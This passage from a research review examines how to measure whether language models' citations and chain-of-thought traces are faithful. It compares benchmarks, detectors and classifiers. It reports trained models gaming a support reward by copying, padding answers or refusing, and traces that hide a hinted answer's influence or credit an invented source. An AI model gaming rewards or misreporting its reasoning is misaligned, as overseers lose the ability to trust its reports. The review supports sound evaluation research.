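Readers don't clearly prefer the answers, even though they contain many more supported sentences. This may be because some of the extra sentences replace copied ones and others may be padding. On the three datasets with reference answers, the share of the reference's key points that the answers covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. The reward doesn't depend on whether a sentence is relevant to the question. In one of the paper's examples, the trained Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered a question about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, then explained that jackpot winners can choose between a lump sum and 30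 annual payments. That sentence is authored, supported and not implied by the question, so it would earn credit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the same weakness in rewards for factual precision, which a model can satisfy with accurate detail that doesn't answer the question.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The copy test compares only words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. However, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations. The tests are only as reliable as the entailment model. The study includes no model above nine billion parameters and only one training run for each rival method. The reward also discourages justified refusals. The trained models answered most of the questions that the originals had rightly refused because the passages lacked the answer, and on those questions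 the model judge usually preferred the refusal.

Like the other rewards for support, this one doesn't test whether a claim came from memory. It also gives no credit for a word-for-word quotation, whose source is usually obvious.

### When copying is useful

The models in this study were told to answer in their own words, so copying broke their instructions. In other settings, readers sometimes want copied text. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people rate answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from source extracts to free rewriting. People checked quoted sentences fastest, and paraphrasing the quotations added more than 40% to the checking time. In a sample of citations, Worledge and colleagues found errors in 3 of 1,383 from the quoted answers and 23 of 998 from answers that condensed and reworded the quotations.

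All three errors in the quoted answers came from taking text out of context. One answer stated that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one, quoting a sentence that was an option in a multiple-choice question.

Quoted answers were also less useful. One answer to a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country quoted four facts about the films and directors but never concluded "no". *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found a similar conflict among commercial search engines. Their citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with how useful people found their answers, because engines that copied closely often copied text that didn't answer the question. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quoting for tasks such as finding passages in legal documents, and rewording for tasks such as explaining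 medical records to patients.

Copying may make a model depend more on its documents. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used preference optimization to train models to reuse wording from their passages. On FaithEval, a test with counterfactual passages, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for a version trained with Context-DPO. The comparison favours their method because 241 of its 365 training examples came from FaithEval, although they removed those examples from the test. They also added correct answers to the preferred responses and wrong answers to some of the rejected ones, so copying may not account for the whole gain.

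An exact quotation doesn't always support the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer clinical questions in their own words and attach a guideline quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one case, it advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation confirmed only the dose and purpose, not the timing. When a model judge searched the guideline sections Claude had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so most of the missing support was in those sections but not in the quotations.

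### What to report with a support score

For tasks that require an answer in the model's own words, the most useful addition to the support score is the number of supported sentences per answer that the model wrote itself, not counting empty ones. This number falls when a model copies, shortens its answers or refuses, all of which can raise the support score. Adding irrelevant facts doesn't lower it, so a report also needs answer accuracy or coverage of a reference answer.

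The share of copied words, the length of answers and the refusal rate show which shortcut a model has taken. Refusals need separate rates for questions the documents answer and questions they don't, because a single rate can't distinguish caution from evasion. When a task calls for quotation, copying isn't a fault, and the relevant measures are the share of quotations that match the source exactly and the share that fully support their claims.

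Reports should also give all of these measures for the untrained model, since a copy share of 40% after training could be an increase or a decrease. The training reward can't replace these measures. *DR Tulu* (2025), which included a citation reward, found that higher training reward did not necessarily bring better benchmark results.

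## Testing the faithfulness measures themselves

A faithfulness score is only useful if it rises when a model's account becomes more faithful. Researchers can rarely check this because, although they can record every number inside an open-weight model, they can't reliably tell from those numbers which facts and steps led to an answer. Most measures have therefore never been checked against a model's actual reasoning. Researchers have often compared measures with one another instead, but agreement between them is weak support because related measures can share a flaw. For example, Lanham and colleagues studied model size using a measure that needs little compute, which they chose because it predicted the results of their tests with truncated traces and inserted mistakes.

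### Answers that reveal their cause

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built a benchmark called BonaFide from tasks whose answers reveal intermediate steps the model must have taken. They can then check a trace against a step they know occurred. They labelled 3,066 traces and used AUROC (0.5 is chance) to score how well existing measures rank faithful traces above unfaithful ones. The best measure scored 0.59 for individual steps and 0.70 for whole traces, which means that it wrongly ranked the unfaithful trace higher in about three in ten pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful trace.

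*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of the BonaFide benchmark, in which each question comes with a hint that points to a wrong answer. For example, a question might ask when an obscure society was founded. The true answer is 1891, but the metadata in the prompt gives 1874. A model that answers "1874" almost certainly took it from the metadata. BonaFide keeps only the traces that end in the hinted answer. It labels a trace faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it omits the hint or attributes the answer to an invented source. This part has 1,016 traces from ten models, and 87.5% of them are unfaithful. A detector that called every trace unfaithful would therefore have an accuracy of 87.5% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

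The design shows that the hint influenced the answer, which most tests cannot do. People can still disagree about whether a trace acknowledges the hint, since that is a judgement about a text. Zaman and Srivastava would also call some of the traces that omit the hint incomplete rather than unfaithful.

### Labels from expert readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (ICLR 2026) uses human judgement as its standard. Four models answered questions on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine, and two experts in language model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 traces. Each expert first worked alone, marking whether a trace was faithful and, if not, which steps were responsible. They then discussed their disagreements, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was between 0.81 and 0.97 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Because this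 was measured after the discussions, it doesn't show how often two people would reach the same verdict independently.

*FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable and uses visible signs of unfaithfulness instead. The most common sign was a skipped step (24.4%), followed by an explanation that selectively favoured one answer (19.7%). However, a trace could show neither sign and still have had no influence on the answer, and one that skipped a step might still record what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here, because the annotators judged how the reasoning looked. BonaFide's labels are based on a known cause of the model's answer, but they cover only tasks built to reveal that cause. *FaithCoT-Bench* applies its expert labels to ordinary questions, for which the cause of the answer is unknown.

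*FaithCoT-Bench* then tested eleven detection methods, including two baselines. The table gives F1 scores for finding unfaithful traces, averaged here over the four sets of questions:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39.8 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Truncating the trace | 50.7 | 40.1 | 27.1 | 45.9 |
| Inserting a mistake | 56.7 | 47.5 | 35.1 | 40.1 |
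| Model judge, step by step | 66.6 | 61.5 | 51.4 | 38.9 |
| Model judge, whole trace | 73.6 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 47.4 |

Model judges did best overall, which is unsurprising because they read the same text as the annotators and look for the same signs. Their success shows they can predict expert opinion. Inserting mistakes worked best on algebra, where an answer usually depends on each step.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, judges scored lower on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini mostly because unfaithful traces were rarer for those two models. The paper concludes that stronger models write misleading traces that are harder to detect, but random guessing also scored lower on those models, since F1 falls when unfaithful traces are rarer. The whole-trace judge beat random guessing by 34 points for Llama, 31 for Qwen, 32 for GPT-4o-mini and 24 for Gemini.

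### Different labels favour different measures

Wang and colleagues ran the same measures on both benchmarks. They fed each question and trace through Qwen3-4B and, separately, Llama-3.1-8B. These are the AUROC scores, with the four parts of *FaithCoT-Bench* averaged:

| Measure | BonaFide hints, Qwen | Expert labels, Qwen | BonaFide hints, Llama | Expert labels, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncating the trace | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
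| Answer tracing | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Information gain | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues' trained detector | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Answer tracing and information gain both use the probabilities a model gives to tokens. Information gain was the best of the three untrained measures on the hints and the worst on the expert labels, so a researcher would choose a different measure depending on the benchmark. Truncation was close to chance on the hints, probably because a trace can affect the answer without mentioning the hint.

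These scores have a serious limitation, because other models wrote nearly all the traces. If Qwen3-4B changes its answer when another model's trace is truncated, this shows that Qwen3-4B depended on the text, not that the original model did. The trained detector has the same problem. It uses Qwen's or Llama's internal activations, which depend only on the text supplied and so can't contain extra information about how another model computed its answer. On BonaFide, the words that contributed most to one group of the detector's features included "text", "provided" and "statement". The detector may have learned to recognize traces that refer to the material in the prompt, which is close to how BonaFide defines a faithful trace.

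Information gain's score of 0.85 is higher than BonaFide's best score of 0.70, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used only the misleading hints and replayed the traces through a different model.

### The same answer for different reasons

Another way to create a known truth is to edit the information stored in a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made two edited versions of a model that gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version represents Rihanna as a researcher and the other represents her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, so a good measure should score it higher than "she is a lawyer" when testing the first version. Because both versions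 give the same answer, its correctness can't be used to distinguish the faithful explanation from the unfaithful one.

The score for a measure F is the share of pairs it puts in the right order:

D(F) = share of pairs with F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation)

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using fact-checking, analogy, counting and multi-step reasoning tasks. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Measures with continuous scores did better than those with yes-or-no verdicts, partly because the evaluation formula counts two equal verdicts as a failure.

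The truth is known here only if the edit worked and the model uses the edited fact to answer. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote most of the explanations themselves to make sure they included the edited fact, so the models weren't explaining their own answers in the main experiments.

A measure can also separate two models reliably but rank them backwards. Jia and colleagues compared two models whose order of faithfulness they already knew from how often each acknowledged influences on its answers. Their measures based on entropy and on gradients gave the same order. The measure based on removing the trace showed a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction, because removing the trace changed the more faithful model's answers less. Without the known order, this result would have looked like clear evidence that the less faithful model was the more faithful one.

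### Three classifiers on the same traces

Even a simple measure, such as the share of traces that acknowledge a hint, depends on who or what reads the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, in which 12 models had switched to a hinted answer:

- **Keyword patterns.** A program searched for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the traces as faithful.
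- **Patterns plus judges.** Three language models voted on the traces that the patterns had missed. The total rose to 82.6%. It could only rise, because the judges never reviewed a trace that the patterns had accepted.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.** This judge decided whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7% as faithful.

The gap between the last two classifiers depended heavily on the kind of hint. Kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

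| Hint | Patterns plus judges | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| A supposedly stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| The grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Young also lists results by hint for the patterns alone. These average about 82%, which doesn't match the overall figure of 74.4%, although the results by model do.

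When the hint was a professor's opinion, the combined classifier accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the classifier rejected. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then says its own analysis also led to B. The classifier accepts the trace because its patterns match the mention of the professor, while Claude rejects it because it judges the mention incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's seems closer to the meaning of faithfulness, because the model gave a different answer without the hint, which makes its claim to have reached B independently doubtful. But some answers change by chance between runs, and in those cases the claim could be true.

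The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined classifier, at 98.9%, but seventh under the Claude judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90. The rates in Young's *Lie to Me* match the Claude judge's, including 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which the combined classifier scored at 94.8% on the same traces.

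Young had no human labels, so the comparison can't establish which classifier is most accurate. But it shows that when studies use different classifiers, a gap of 10 or 20 points between their results may not reflect any difference between the models.

### Training towards one measure

If several measures track the same property, training a model to score well on one should raise its scores on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called FaithMATE. They sampled several reasoning traces for each question and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or, with preference optimization, to favour it over the lowest-scoring one, and applied all the measures to the trained model.

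They used three models, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six measures. Four of the measures use Lanham and colleagues' edits to the trace. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that influence the trace with those that influence the answer. The sixth makes the model forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time and records how often the answer changes.

Training towards one kind of edit improved a different kind in 96 of 144 cases (67%). If training had no consistent effect, roughly half should improve, so the measures do share something, but not enough to be interchangeable. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The scores are the average fall in the probability of the original answer after each edit. Higher is better, except for paraphrasing, where the ideal is zero:

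| Trained towards | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Filler text | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Truncation | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler text | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training towards filler text improved the truncation score more than training towards truncation did. Training towards inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse, as it did in 8 of 12 cases across the study. Sun and colleagues argue that this happens because a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the trace changes, but scores well on the other three tests by changing its answer. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change will therefore improve on those three tests and get worse on paraphrasing.

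Combining the weight changes from two trained models produced much larger gains on most measures. Combining the models trained towards truncation and filler text raised the truncation score to 0.376 but lowered the paraphrasing score to −0.040. Reporting only the truncation score would have made the combined model look three times as faithful as the original.

Sun and colleagues recommend the forgetting measure as a training target because its gains transferred more consistently, but the difference is small. Training towards forgetting improved the other measures in 47 of 55 cases (85%), and training towards an edit improved the forgetting measure in 40 of 48 (83%).

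Gains on several measures at once also don't prove that the traces became more faithful. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in every configuration, by 6 to 8 points on average. If training made the models more confident in their original answers, an edit could have lowered the probability of those answers by a larger amount, and several scores could have risen for that reason alone. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have tested whether any of the measures is valid.

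### When a measure follows accuracy

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) gave an early warning about the validity of faithfulness measures. In their study of model size, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a reasoning trace, and took a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham and colleagues applied this measure to three families of older models, including Llama 2, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

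The smallest models often looked unfaithful because they favoured one letter whatever the question was. In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options differently in the two runs, which lowered one small model's unfaithfulness score by 73 points. With the options shuffled, more accurate models scored as less faithful, and the correlation between accuracy and unfaithfulness was about 0.95 (R² = 0.91).

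The revised version from June 2024 replaced the shuffling with a correction. It divides the original score by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. R² was then 0.74, compared with only 0.025 for the uncorrected score. Three invented models, each answering questions with four options, show why the correction makes so much difference:

| Model | Accuracy | Same answer with and without trace | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
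|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 25% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4 |

The uncorrected score is the same for the model that always picks A and the one that is always right, so it correlates only weakly with accuracy. The corrected score is 1 for both inaccurate models and 4 for the accurate one. An accurate model changes its answer letter when the correct option moves, which makes the divisor small, so the corrected score partly measures accuracy. None of these scores depends on whether the model used its trace.

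Han and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation with accuracy (0.090) in their test with planted errors. The two results are compatible. Han and colleagues removed overall differences between models and between tasks before calculating the correlation, and they didn't score models by whether their answers stayed the same with and without a trace. Bentham and colleagues pooled models ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, many of which did no better than guessing, so their result mostly reflected differences in ability.

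In the expert labels of *FaithCoT-Bench*, by contrast, accuracy and faithfulness are positively related. The annotators judged 605 of 790 traces with correct answers faithful (77%), compared with 189 of 393 traces with wrong answers (48%). Wrong answers may come with less faithful reasoning, or the annotators may have noticed more flaws when the answer was wrong. Accuracy can therefore have a negative, negligible or positive relation to faithfulness, depending on the measure and on which models and questions researchers compare, so these results don't justify using accuracy as a substitute for faithfulness.

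### From reasoning traces to cited documents

These benchmarks mostly test reasoning traces on questions without documents, so their scores can't be applied directly to citations, but the weaknesses they reveal probably apply there too. The deletion test has a problem like the one Bentham and colleagues found. Suppose a model reads a passage for every question but has also memorized 60% of the answers. Deleting the passages can then change at most about 40% of its answers. If further training raises the memorized share to 80%, the limit falls to 20%, and the model would look less faithful because it knows more, even if it still reads every passage.

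Support scores also depend on the judge, so Young's advice to run at least two classifiers on the same outputs applies to them too. *MedAgent-R1* did this with two model judges and got similar fabrication rates. It's also important to check whether systems rank the same under different judges, particularly when one judge accepts a passage on the right topic and another requires it to establish every part of the claim. A raw rate also needs a baseline, as Khan and Bhuyan's control without planted words illustrates.

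Documents make faithfulness easier to establish in one respect, because experimenters decide what the documents contain. They could invent a fact and put it in a single passage. If the answer includes that fact, the model must have taken it from that passage, and a citation to the passage is faithful. They could get known cases of post-rationalization from Gao and colleagues' baseline, in which a model answers without any passages and a search system attaches citations afterwards. They could then calculate how well each measure separates the faithful citations from the post-rationalized ones. They would need to match the claims for length, topic and familiarity, because otherwise a measure could separate the two groups by detecting which facts are invented.

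Abbas and colleagues came closest to such a test when they scored deletion against labels from edited passages, but those labels came from another behavioural test rather than from a known cause.

Zaman and Srivastava's paired explanations could be adapted too, because in their main experiments they edited the models' beliefs by putting the new fact in the prompt, which is close to supplying a document. For the question "Is Munich the capital of Germany?", one document could give Berlin as the capital and another could give Bonn. The answer is "No" in both cases, but each document fits a different explanation. A measure that can't be used to match each explanation to its document doesn't measure reliance on the evidence, even if it predicts correct answers well.
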